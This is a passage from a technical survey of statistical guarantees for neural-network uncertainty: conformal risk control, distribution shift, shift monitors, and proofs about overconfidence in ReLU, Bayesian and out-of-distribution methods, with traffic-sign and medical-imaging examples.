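The proof again relies on symmetry. Suppose the developer knew the correct outline for the new scan and could choose the smallest λ that kept the average loss over all n + 1 scans at or below α. Because the scans are exchangeable, the new scan's expected loss would equal the expected average, and so be at most α. In practice, the developer chooses λ as if the new scan had the largest possible loss, so the real λ is at least as large as the hypothetical one. A larger λ cannot increase the loss, so the real expected loss is also at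 most α. For plain coverage, the procedure is identical to split conformal prediction.

The guarantee is nearly tight when the scans are independent and the losses do not jump at fixed values of λ. The expected loss is then at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 9.8% in the example.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the method on 1,781 images of gut polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, from five public collections. They used an existing network called PraNet and set a target missed share of 10%. They split the images at random 1,000 times, each time using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. The missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the target, but if the results roughly followed a bell curve, the missed share exceeded 10% in about 45% of the splits. Part of that variation comes from the limited number of test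 images.

The loss must not rise as λ increases. Without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever target the developer chose. The share of outlined pixels that are healthy violates the condition, because enlarging an outline can raise or lower that share. A developer can instead replace the loss at each λ with its highest value at that λ or any larger one. The guarantee then holds, but the outlines are useful only if the original loss rarely rises.

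The remaining error rate satisfies the condition, so a developer can use conformal risk control to choose the sign classifier's threshold directly. The error rate among accepted answers may not satisfy it, because a higher threshold removes correct answers as well as wrong ones.

### Risk-controlling sets and Learn Then Test

A hospital that calibrates its software once may want protection against an unlucky set of calibration scans. With a risk-controlling prediction set, the expected loss on future scans is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration data. Raising the rank in conformal prediction gives the same kind of guarantee for coverage, and risk-controlling prediction sets extend it to general losses. Both methods require independent draws.

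Learn Then Test achieves this guarantee for losses that rise and fall as well. Angelopoulos and Bates describe it in three steps.

1. List the candidate thresholds, for example 1,000 values of λ between 0 and 1.
2. For each one, test the hypothesis that its true expected loss is above α. For losses between 0 and 1, a valid p-value is exp(−2n(α − R(λ))²) if R(λ) is below α, and 1 otherwise. A small p-value means that such a low average would be unlikely if the true loss were too high.
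3. Keep the thresholds that pass after a correction for the number of tests. Any of them satisfies the guarantee, so the developer can choose the one with the most useful outlines.

The correction is needed because, among 1,000 unsafe thresholds, some could pass a 5% test by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests, so each threshold would have to pass at 0.005%. Fixed-sequence testing is usually less strict. The developer sets the order before looking at the data, starting with the threshold most likely to be safe, which here is the one that gives the largest outline. The developer then tests the thresholds in that order, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure.

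The choice of test makes a large difference. The table shows the highest average loss that each procedure allows on 1,000 calibration scans when α is 10% and δ is 5%. The sharper p-value, Hoeffding–Bentkus, combines two bounds on how far an average can differ from its true value.

| Procedure | Highest average loss allowed |
|---|---|
| Conformal risk control (average guarantee only) | 9.9% |
| Fixed sequence, sharper p-value | 8.0% |
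| Fixed sequence, simple p-value | 6.1% |
| Bonferroni over 1,000 thresholds, simple p-value | 3.0% |

A lower allowance means larger outlines that include more healthy tissue, so a developer should use the sharper p-value and a fixed sequence wherever a natural order exists.

The same procedure can control several risks together. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, one threshold determines whether an input is too unfamiliar to process, and another determines the size of the prediction set. The procedure tests for pairs of thresholds that wrongly reject at most 5% of familiar inputs and give 90% coverage on those accepted. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the system will catch unfamiliar inputs.

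### Free text from language models

Free text is harder because nobody can list every possible answer and keep the plausible ones. For short answers, *Conformal Risk Control* includes a method that limits a loss based on how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. For longer text, the usual approach divides an answer into separate factual claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a calibrated threshold. This can guarantee, for example, that at least 90% of the shortened answers contain no false claim. Another approach samples several answers and keeps enough of them for the set to contain an acceptable one 90% of the time. Both guarantees are averages over questions like those used for calibration, so they give no assurance about a particular answer. They also depend on what the people who labelled the calibration answers judged to be false or acceptable.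 A model can satisfy the first guarantee by deleting nearly everything it wrote, and one answer in ten with a false claim would be far too many for medical questions.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Conformal prediction fixes the probability of error and varies the size of the prediction set. Michael Kläs, Lisa Jöckel and their colleagues developed the uncertainty wrapper, which instead keeps the network's single answer for each input and gives each answer its own upper bound on the probability that it is wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares the statistical guarantees of the two approaches.

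A wrapper doesn't need access to the network's internals, so a carmaker can use one even if its supplier keeps the weights secret. The developer first lists properties of the input that affect the error rate and that the car can measure while driving, such as rain, darkness and the size of the sign in pixels. A decision tree then uses these properties to divide inputs into regions with different error rates. For each region, the developer counts the network's errors on separate calibration data and calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate. In use, the wrapper finds the region of the current input and reports that region's bound. Another component estimates whether the car is outside the conditions for which the developer designed the system.

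Suppose the tree produces three regions. The bounds below each hold with 95% confidence.

| Region | Calibration signs | Errors | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% |
| Snow by day | 200 | 20 | 14% |
| Snow at night | 60 | 0 | 4.9% |

In the last row, the network made no errors on snowy nights, but the bound is still 4.9% because the sample has only 60 signs. For all three bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each one needs a higher confidence level, such as 98.3%.

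For a safety engineer, this output is often more convenient than a prediction set. The formula for accidents per hour is best applied to each kind of weather separately, and the wrapper supplies an error rate for each. The car can also hand over control when the bound exceeds a limit. Within a region, however, the bound still applies only to the average error rate. If some signs in clear daylight have stickers on them, and none of the listed properties captures this, the wrapper gives 0.26% for those signs too.

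Mondrian conformal prediction also works region by region, and *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends it to risk control, so that every group meets the same limit on its expected loss. The dissertation *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) points out that such guarantees need a calibration set for every class. The wrapper similarly needs calibration data for every region, so adding regions to the tree makes each bound looser unless the developer collects more data.

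### Valid but useless output

A common objection to conformal methods is that the guarantee holds even for a worthless model. Angelopoulos and Bates accept this: if the scores are random noise, the sets contain a random selection of labels, just large enough for the required coverage. For the 43 German traffic signs, that is again about 39 labels. Similarly, an outline around the entire scan would include all of the tumour.

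This is better than softmax confidence, which can be 97% for a wrong answer. A set of 39 labels at least makes it clear that the system has almost no information about which sign it is. But the objection does mean that coverage alone is little indication of a product's quality. A buyer also needs to know how large the sets are and how often they contain only one label.

Better training can make the output more useful without weakening the guarantee. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) includes the calibration step in training, so the network learns to produce outlines that are good after risk control. In a test with PraNet, the paper compared this approach with risk control on the original network and on a network retrained with an ordinary loss. All three kept the expected share of missed tumour pixels at its target. The new training reduced the share of healthy pixels wrongly marked as tumour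 by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the target.

When a system acts on only some of its prediction sets, those sets may have lower coverage than the guarantee promises for all sets together. Suppose the sets cover 90% of 10,000 signs, and the car acts only on the 6,000 with a single label. All 1,000 misses could be among those 6,000, so as many as one in six of the car's readings could be wrong. The guarantee still limits wrong single-label sets as a share of all signs, because each one is a miss. To keep them to at most one in 20,000 signs, the developer can set α to 1/20,000, if there are enough calibration signs.

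If the error rate among accepted cases matters, the developer can calibrate on those cases alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage then holds among accepted inputs if the selection rule does not depend on the order of the examples. For instance, a car might act only when its ensemble's disagreement is below 0.1 bits. The developer applies the same rule to the calibration signs and calculates the conformal threshold from those that pass. If 60% pass, about 600 of 1,000 calibration signs remain, and coverage varies more from one calibration set to the next.

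## Keeping a guarantee when the data change

When a car calibrated in summer drives in winter, or a hospital replaces its scanner, the new data are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data. After such a distribution shift, the prediction sets may contain the right answer much less often than the target rate.

There is a simple limit on how far coverage can fall. Let P be the distribution of the calibration cases and Q the distribution of the cases in use. The total variation distance d(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. It is zero if the two are identical and one if they have no cases in common. "The prediction set contains the right answer" is one such event, so

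coverage in use ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q)

If the total variation distance between the calibration data and the new data is 0.2, a 95% coverage guarantee falls to 75%. Actual coverage can fall that far. Suppose 5% of the road signs in the calibration data have snow on them, and the prediction sets are right on every clear sign and wrong on every snowy one, so coverage is 95%. If the snowy share rises to 25% in winter and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.2 and coverage is exactly 75%.

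Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, point out that an additive loss is especially serious when the target error rate is very low. For a target of one in 20,000, a distance of 0.001 allows an error rate of about one in 950. A limit on the ratio between new and old probabilities is more useful here. If no event becomes more than five times as probable, as in the snow example, the error rate can rise at most fivefold, to one in 4,000.

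Developers rarely know the distance, because it depends on inputs and labels together, and nobody has the labels when the car reads the signs. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) notes that unlabelled data could give an estimate only by assuming that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. Even with labels, a sample reveals little about how much two distributions of images overlap, because almost every image is unique. A developer with enough labelled data to estimate the distance could use those data to recalibrate instead.

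A bound based on this distance can also be far too pessimistic. If a computer can always tell the images of two cameras apart, the distance is one and the bound guarantees nothing, even if the network works equally well on both. Barber and colleagues prove a tighter bound that depends only on the scores. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a simple predictor of vehicle paths that is moved from Boston to Singapore. The streets look different, but the 90th percentile of its errors was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* also uses the scores to bound the loss, with unlabelled data from the new conditions.

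### Coverage measured under real shift

In medicine, coverage can fall far below its target when the data change. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) trained deep networks on photographs from an Indian hospital to grade diabetic eye disease. They calibrated on 366 held-out images from the same collection, and coverage on other images from it was close to the target. On 1,744 images from another region, a vision transformer with adaptive prediction sets had 63.2% coverage at a 90% target and 71.4% at a 95% target.

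In a third collection, severe disease made up 18% of the images, compared with 5% of the training images. One network's prediction sets included the correct grade for only 75% of these severe cases, although the target was 95%. Allowing only sets of adjacent grades raised this to 94.5%, but the average set then contained three of the five possible grades.

The most direct way to restore the guarantee is to recalibrate on labelled examples from the new site. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* tested this on retinal scans. At one new site, the network named a single disease for 94.8% of scans, but its prediction sets had only 75.4% coverage. After recalibration with 10% of the site's labels, coverage rose to 95.4%, and the network named a single disease for only 20.7% of scans. Recalibration enlarged the sets but did not make the network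 better at reading the scans. At another site, the same network had kept 92.1% coverage without any local labels. For blood-cell images, *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalibrated on 1,000 images from a new collection and measured 90.2% coverage on another 1,000, against a 90% target.

You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, predicted deaths in intensive care from 106,488 records at 82 hospitals. With a tree-based model, overall coverage at new hospitals was 89.5%, but the prediction sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the sets could miss most deaths and still come close to the 90% target. Calibrating by predicted risk and outcome together raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but the sets then contained both outcomes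 for 63.7% of patients.

Pooling hospitals is similarly misleading, because 80% coverage at one hospital and 100% at another can average 90%. You et al. also calibrated separately for patients with and without a particular measurement. For a small neural network, this reduced the worst group's deviation from the target by 1.24 percentage points when they pooled the hospitals, but by only 0.07 points when they examined each hospital separately.

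*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports a more dramatic result, but the evidence is weaker. When kidney-disease classifiers were moved from Indian to American patients, coverage was only 21% to 25% against a 90% target. However, there were only 97 American patients, seven of the 24 inputs were missing and were filled with typical values from the training data, and none of the models was a deep network.

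Shift can also raise coverage. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated predictions of vehicle paths on slow traffic and tested them on fast traffic. Coverage was 99.8% at a 90% target because the fast vehicles followed straighter paths. The paper concludes that coverage never falls short under a change of speed, but it tested only the change from slow to fast. A threshold calibrated on the easier, fast traffic would have been too low for slow traffic. The paper also reports 90.9% average coverage for pedestrians in five scenes absent from training, but it calibrated on half of each scene's data, so this result supports recalibrating on local data.

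### Reweighting when only the inputs change

If a developer has only unlabelled images from the new conditions, reweighting the old calibration data may be enough. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed this in 2019 for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but a given input still has the same chance of each label. Let r(x) be the ratio of the input's probability density in use to its density in the calibration data. Each calibration example gets the weight

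wᵢ = r(xᵢ) / [r(x₁) + … + r(xₙ) + r(x_new)]

The threshold is the lowest score at which the total weight of the calibration examples with scores up to that value reaches 1 − α. If the ratios are correct, coverage is at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by supposing that we see all n + 1 cases but don't know which is the new one. Under exchangeability, each case is equally likely to be the new one, but after the shift, case i is the new one with probability wᵢ.

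In the snow example, a snowy sign has a ratio of 25%/5% = 5 and a clear sign has a ratio of 75%/95% = 0.79. With 1,000 calibration signs, the 50 snowy ones have a quarter of the total weight. The unequal weights make the threshold only about as precise as one set with 540 equally weighted signs.

For whole images, the developer must estimate the ratio r(x) in thousands of dimensions, and the guarantee no longer holds exactly if the estimate is wrong. Even a correct ratio can make the output useless. If a new image is more than about 111 times as common in use as in the 1,000 calibration examples, its weight exceeds 10%, and a method with a 90% target must return every label. An image of a kind that never occurs in the calibration data has no finite ratio.

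The assumption about labels can also fail. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) resampled familiar test images to change only the mix of classes, and coverage fell below the target. For this label shift, the developer can weight examples with one ratio per class, provided that each class still looks the same. In hospitals, the scanner and the mix of diseases may both change, and then neither set of weights is right. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* classified pancreatic cancers in a new group of patients and reported 84.7% coverage at a 95% target, with or without reweighting.

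### Giving older data less weight

If data drift gradually, recent examples are usually more relevant than old ones. Barber and colleagues therefore fix the weights in advance, without estimating any ratio. A common choice is wᵢ = ρ^(age of example i), with ρ slightly below one. At ρ = 0.99, an example 100 signs old has about 37% of the weight of a new one. If the examples are independent,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σᵢ w̃ᵢ dᵢ

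where w̃ᵢ is the weight of example i divided by the total weight, including one for the new case, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new case. An old example does little harm if its weight is small. If the data are in fact exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the full guarantee remains.

If the distribution moves by at most ε from one sign to the next, coverage falls by at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is 2 percentage points for ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99. If the distribution changed suddenly k signs ago, coverage falls by at most ρᵏ. With the same ρ, that is 37 points after 100 signs and 5 points after 300.

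Barber and colleagues tested the method on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, with linear regression as the predictor. At a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction had 85.2% coverage and the weighted version 89.0%, with intervals about 7% wider. When the regression also gave more weight to recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than those from ordinary conformal prediction.

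These weights suit only moderate error targets. With ρ = 0.99 and a long history, the new case has 1% of the total weight, so the method must return every label if the target error rate is below 1%. A target of one in 20,000 needs ρ of at least 0.99995. At that value, the drift bound stays below one in 20,000 only if the distribution moves by no more than about one part in a billion per sign, which a developer would have no way to check.

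### Worst-case sets for a stated amount of change

Instead of estimating the shift, a developer can specify the largest shift the guarantee must cover. If the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is at most δ, calibrating at an error rate of α − δ keeps the error rate in deployment at or below α. To guarantee 90% coverage at distances up to 0.05, the developer calibrates for 95%. If δ is as large as α, the prediction sets must contain every label. Cauchois and colleagues developed this approach for a broader family of distances called f-divergences.

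A more specific description of the shift gives smaller sets. If a carmaker knows that snow will cover between 5% and 40% of signs, it can calculate the reweighted threshold for every share in that range and use the highest. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage then holds for any ratio r(x) on the developer's list. A list that is too short may omit the real shift, but if it includes every possible ratio, the method has to provide coverage at each input, which makes the sets uninformative.

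The same idea works for small disturbances of the input, such as sensor noise or a deliberate change to a few pixels. If no disturbance of the stated size can change the score of any label by more than M, the set

{ y : s(x, y) ≤ q + M }

computed from the disturbed image contains every label that the ordinary set would have contained for the clean one. Coverage therefore stays at 1 − α. The difficulty is to prove a small M for a large network, because a loose limit lets nearly every label into the set.

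In robotics, the machine itself may cause the shift. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a car whose controller becomes more cautious once it receives prediction sets. Other drivers respond to the car's new behaviour, so calibration data collected with the old controller no longer match how they drive. The paper alternates between collecting data with the current controller and recalibrating until the sets stabilize. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) uses worst-case sets for a similar problem. It divides traffic situations into regions and raises each region's threshold according to the region's size. This method assumes that the distribution of prediction errors changes only gradually between situations, an assumption that sudden braking could violate.

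### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the data. Their method starts from an error level α₁ and adjusts it after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is one if the last set missed the answer and zero otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a 10% target and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and each hit raises it by 0.001. If the level falls below zero, the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it exceeds one, the set is empty and must miss. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since it cannot drift away, hits and misses have to balance in the long run. After T cases,

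|average error − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.91/(0.01 × T), or 91/T.

| Signs read | Greatest distance from the target | Possible average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.9% to 19.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.0091 | 9.1% to 10.9% |

The bound rules out nothing after 100 signs but is tight after 10,000. A car that passes 20 signs an hour needs 500 hours of driving to pass 10,000.

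Even then, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. Suppose a car's prediction sets include the correct answer for 450 signs in a row in clear weather, and the level rises from 0.1 to 0.55. A snowstorm follows, and the sets miss all of the next 50 signs, which brings the level back to 0.1. After 20 such cycles, the car has read 10,000 signs with exactly the guaranteed 10% average error rate, but its sets missed every sign in every storm. The clear weather made those misses more likely, because each correct set made the next one smaller. A safety engineer should therefore not use a long-run average as evidence about a particular drive.

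Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility with γ = 0.005. Over rolling two-year windows, its coverage stayed near 90% for all 12 stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed to keep coverage near 90%. Averaging coverage over two years is reasonable for a long-term investor, but a driver needs it to hold over much shorter periods.

A large step size responds quickly but makes the sets fluctuate more. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with any fixed step, a closely related method that adjusts the threshold directly keeps swinging between almost no coverage and almost complete coverage, even on independent draws from one distribution. With steps that shrink over time, the method can settle down on stable data. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves a long-run bound for shrinking steps too. However,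 they make a system that has been running for years slow to react to a new shift. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) learns the step size from the data and also bounds the error over shorter periods, under extra smoothness assumptions.

Low target error rates are a problem here as well. With a target of one in 20,000 and γ = 0.01, a single miss pushes the level so far below zero that the sets contain every speed limit for about the next 20,000 signs. The method also needs the right answer after each decision, which is easy to get for a stock price but not for a diagnosis.

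### Noticing that the assumption has failed

Because none of these repairs covers every shift, the system also needs a monitor. One kind tests exchangeability continuously by betting against it. For each new case, it calculates a p-value, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score. While the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the usual description, which *WATCH* (2025) follows, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each p-value. One simple bet from Angelopoulos and colleagues multiplies the wealth by

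(1 − p/2) / 0.75

A p-value of 0.05 raises the wealth by 30%, and one of 0.95 lowers it by 30%. The monitor raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 100. If the data are exchangeable, the bet is fair, so the probability that this ever happens is at most 1%, however long the car drives. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes free software for such tests.

The test can be slow to detect a shift. If a shift moves every new score into the upper half of the earlier ones, the wealth grows by about 16% per sign and reaches 100 after about 31 signs. But ordinary signs reduce the wealth by about 2% each, so after 1,000 of them the same shift would typically take about 160 signs to detect. Dividing the initial stake among bets that start at different times shortens this delay.

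Another cause of delay is that shifted scores join the pool of earlier scores, so later shifted scores no longer look unusual. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) discusses a remedy that compares each score with a fixed reference set and subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty in that set.

These tests cannot detect some shifts. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that a drastic change can leave the p-values evenly spread, even if the score uses full knowledge of the original distribution. If the monitor uses the same score and reference pool as the prediction sets, average coverage survives such a change, because a set misses the true value exactly when that value's p-value is at most α. Coverage may still collapse in some conditions, such as snow, while improving in others. If the monitor uses a different score, average coverage can also fall without triggering an alarm.

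Computing the conformal score of the true label requires knowing that label. A monitor without labels can track the network's confidence instead, which often changes with new weather or a new camera. But this monitor cannot detect when the correct answer for the same image changes. For example, when a car crosses from France to Britain, the speed limit signs look similar, but 50 means miles per hour instead of kilometres per hour.

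When labels are available, the simplest check is to count misses. At 90% coverage, the probability of 20 or more misses in 100 cases is 0.2%. If coverage has fallen to 75%, it is about 90%. Repeating the check makes a false alarm more likely, so a clinic that sees 40 patients a day and checks each successive group of 100 has about a one in four chance of at least one false alarm a year. The betting test limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% over the whole period of use.

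Late labels are a bigger obstacle. If the clinic learns the confirmed diagnosis 30 days after each scan, it treats 1,200 patients after a shift before the first relevant label arrives, and another 100 before it has enough labels for the check. If coverage has fallen from 90% to 75%, that means about 195 additional misses. Adaptive conformal inference has the same delay because it updates from the same labels. The clinic can shorten the delay by having a specialist grade ten randomly chosen scans each day. It then has 100 labels after ten days, when it has treated 400 patients and the shift has caused about 60 additional misses.

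## What is proved about Bayesian networks, ensembles and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

If a network's confidence fell whenever an input was unfamiliar, a car could react without waiting for labels. Engineers use Bayesian networks, ensembles and detectors of unfamiliar inputs to try to get this behaviour. It has been proved for only a few methods and disproved for ordinary networks.

### Why ordinary networks become certain far from the data

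Most image classifiers are ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost any input, such a network's confidence approaches 100% as the input is multiplied by a growing factor.

The proof uses the geometry of these networks. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions, and its logits are linear functions of the input within each one. Take an input x and move outwards along the line αx. A straight line cannot re-enter a convex region that it has left, so beyond some value of α it stays in one region for good. With two classes, the logits there are

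f₁(αx) = α v₁·x + a₁ and f₂(αx) = α v₂·x + a₂

Let m = (v₁ − v₂)·x and c = a₁ − a₂. The softmax probability of class 1 is then

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αm + c)))

As α grows, the probability of class 1 tends to 100% if m is positive, and the probability of class 2 does if m is negative. The only exceptions are inputs for which m is zero, which have zero total volume as long as v₁ and v₂ differ. With m = 2 and c = −1, the confidence is 95% at α = 2 and 99.99% at α = 5. Temperature scaling divides αm + c by a constant, so the confidence still tends to 100%, but more slowly.

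The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit. As Hein and colleagues acknowledge, it does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum. They also proved that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored examples, give every class almost the same probability far from the data. The overconfidence therefore comes from the architecture, and a different one can avoid it.

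### Repairs that come with a proof

One repair puts a bell curve over the weights of the last layer, as the last-layer Laplace approximation does. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed it for two classes. Let φ be the features that enter the last layer, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of its weights. With a standard approximation,

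confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = |μ·φ| / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to α. The numerator and the square root then grow at the same rate, so z approaches a limit of at most ‖μ‖/√(πλ/8), where λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction.

The confidence therefore stays below 100%, but possibly only slightly. If ‖μ‖ is 2 and λ is 1, the limit is 96%. If λ is 0.01, the limit is so close to 100% that it is useless. A wider prior lowers the confidence far from the training data, but also on familiar inputs.

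In a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) address this weakness by adding a random function whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the logits, and the confidence falls to 1/K for K classes. It falls slowly, because z shrinks only with the square root of the distance, so an input must be 100 times further away for z to fall by a factor of ten. The added variance is designed to be negligible near the training data. This protects the network's accuracy, but it adds almost no uncertainty for an unfamiliar sign that resembles the training signs.

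Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained a bound that applies at a stated distance. Their model fits one density, p_in, to the training images and another, p_out, to a large collection of assorted images. Both are mixtures of bell curves. The prediction is a weighted average of the softmax probabilities and the uniform distribution, and the weights depend on which density is higher at the input. If b is the ratio of p_in to p_out, and familiar and unfamiliar images are equally common,

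confidence ≤ (1 + Kb) / (K(1 + b))

The bell curves in p_out are wider than those in p_in, so b tends to zero far from the data. With 43 classes of traffic sign, the upper limit on confidence is 2.4% at b = 0.001, 51% at b = 1 and 91% at b = 10.

The bound also covers every image within a ball around a given image. To test other methods, Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise and calculated the largest ball around each in which their own model's confidence was certain to stay below 11%. They then searched each ball for the image to which another method gave its highest confidence. The search succeeded if that confidence exceeded the method's median confidence on familiar images. The table gives their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last column is the probability that a familiar image gets higher confidence than an image from CIFAR-100, which has different classes but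 a similar style.

| Method | Successful searches near noise | Ranks familiar above CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 100% | 87.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.5% | 78.6% |
| Evidential network | 100% | 87.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 95.3% |
| Meinke and Hein's model | 0% | 94.2% |

The test favours Meinke and Hein's model, because they chose the balls where it has a certificate. Still, noise ought to be easy to reject, and five other methods failed in nearly every ball. The last column is more relevant to a car, which is more likely to meet an unknown sign than random noise. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to give low confidence on the same assorted images, has no certificate but did slightly better in that column than the certified model. The proof contributes nothing for unfamiliar inputs near the data, so the improvement there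 evidently comes from the extra training images. When Meinke and Hein trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, their model ranked one pair in five the wrong way round.

The theory behind the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) starts with a result about inputs outside the training domain, where any label might be correct. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) prove that the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss for such an input gives every class the same probability. This holds for the logarithmic loss because the loss is largest when the correct class is the one with the lowest predicted probability, and with K classes that probability cannot exceed 1/K. A good network must therefore be able to measure how far an input is from the training data.

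SNGP's last layer measures distance between features, so the earlier layers must not move unlike images close together. The paper proves a theorem about residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input. Suppose that when a block's input changes, its correction changes by at most a times as much, where a < 1. After B blocks, the distance between two inputs is then at least (1 − a)ᴮ times its original value. With a = 0.5 and ten blocks, this bound still allows two images to end up about a thousand times closer together.

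The theorem also requires as many features as there are pixel values, but classifiers normally compress the image. Liu, Padhy and colleagues call strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable" and aim for an approximate version, which the theorem does not cover. Even a network that preserved distances perfectly could misread, with high confidence, a 30 sign with a strip of tape that makes it look like an 80, because the altered sign is close to the training signs by almost any measure of distance.

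### When detection cannot be learned

Better training cannot always close this gap. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in several settings, no detector trained only on familiar data can approach the best achievable error for every kind of unfamiliar input it might meet. These settings include some in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

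For example, suppose 10% of familiar images show a faint round shape because the sign is far away, and half of all inputs in use are unfamiliar. In one country, the unfamiliar inputs look nothing like signs, so the best detector accepts faint round shapes and makes no errors. In another, every unfamiliar input is a round advertisement that looks just like a distant sign. The best detector there rejects all faint round shapes, including the familiar ones, so it wrongly rejects 5% of all inputs.

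The training data are the same in both countries. A detector that rejects a share q of faint shapes is 5q percentage points worse than the best detector in the first country and 45(1 − q) points worse in the second. The larger of these two gaps is smallest at q = 0.9, where both are 4.5 points, and collecting more familiar images does not reduce it further.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, and they note that their impossibility results need not apply in every practical setting. Each positive result restricts the inputs the detector may receive. A developer who relies on one therefore needs to describe the unfamiliar inputs in advance, as Meinke and Hein did with their second density, and justify that description. For example, a collection of internet photographs may not represent what appears beside a road.

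### What a Bayesian posterior guarantees

Bayesian probabilities match observed frequencies on average if the true weights are drawn at random from the prior, the model with those weights generates the labels, and the computation is exact. For example, averaged over such draws, 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% are right. This does not guarantee that the probabilities will match the frequencies on a carmaker's roads, because those roads are one fixed set that was not drawn from a prior over network weights.

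A wrong prior can make posterior intervals badly misleading even in a simple problem. Suppose a sensor fails in 10% of trials, but the engineer's prior is centred on 1% and carries as much weight as 100 earlier trials. The engineer runs 100 trials and observes ten failures. The 95% posterior interval runs from about 2.8% to 9%, which excludes the true rate. Over many repetitions with the same prior, only about 30% of the 95% intervals would contain the true rate.

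In this example, more trials would eventually outweigh the prior, but a large network has so many weights that the data may never determine some of them. More data also does not correct a wrong model. For instance, an analysis that treats 30 frames of the same sign as independent can produce a posterior more than five times too narrow. Approximations add further errors. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a review of certification for neural networks, reports that standard Bayesian inference tends to underestimate uncertainty and that methods for certifying Bayesian networks do not scale beyond small ones.

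Many researchers blamed the approximations for the faults of Bayesian networks. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested that explanation by making the approximation as good as they could, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. On 512 specialised processors, they drew 720 samples of the weights of a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10. This took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data in ordinary training.

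On clean test images, the result was more accurate than a deep ensemble of 50 networks and had a better likelihood. On corrupted images, it did worst of all the methods compared, and at high levels of corruption even a single ordinary network did better. The comparison included likelihood, which penalises confident errors, so the method lost accuracy without showing enough uncertainty to flag the loss.

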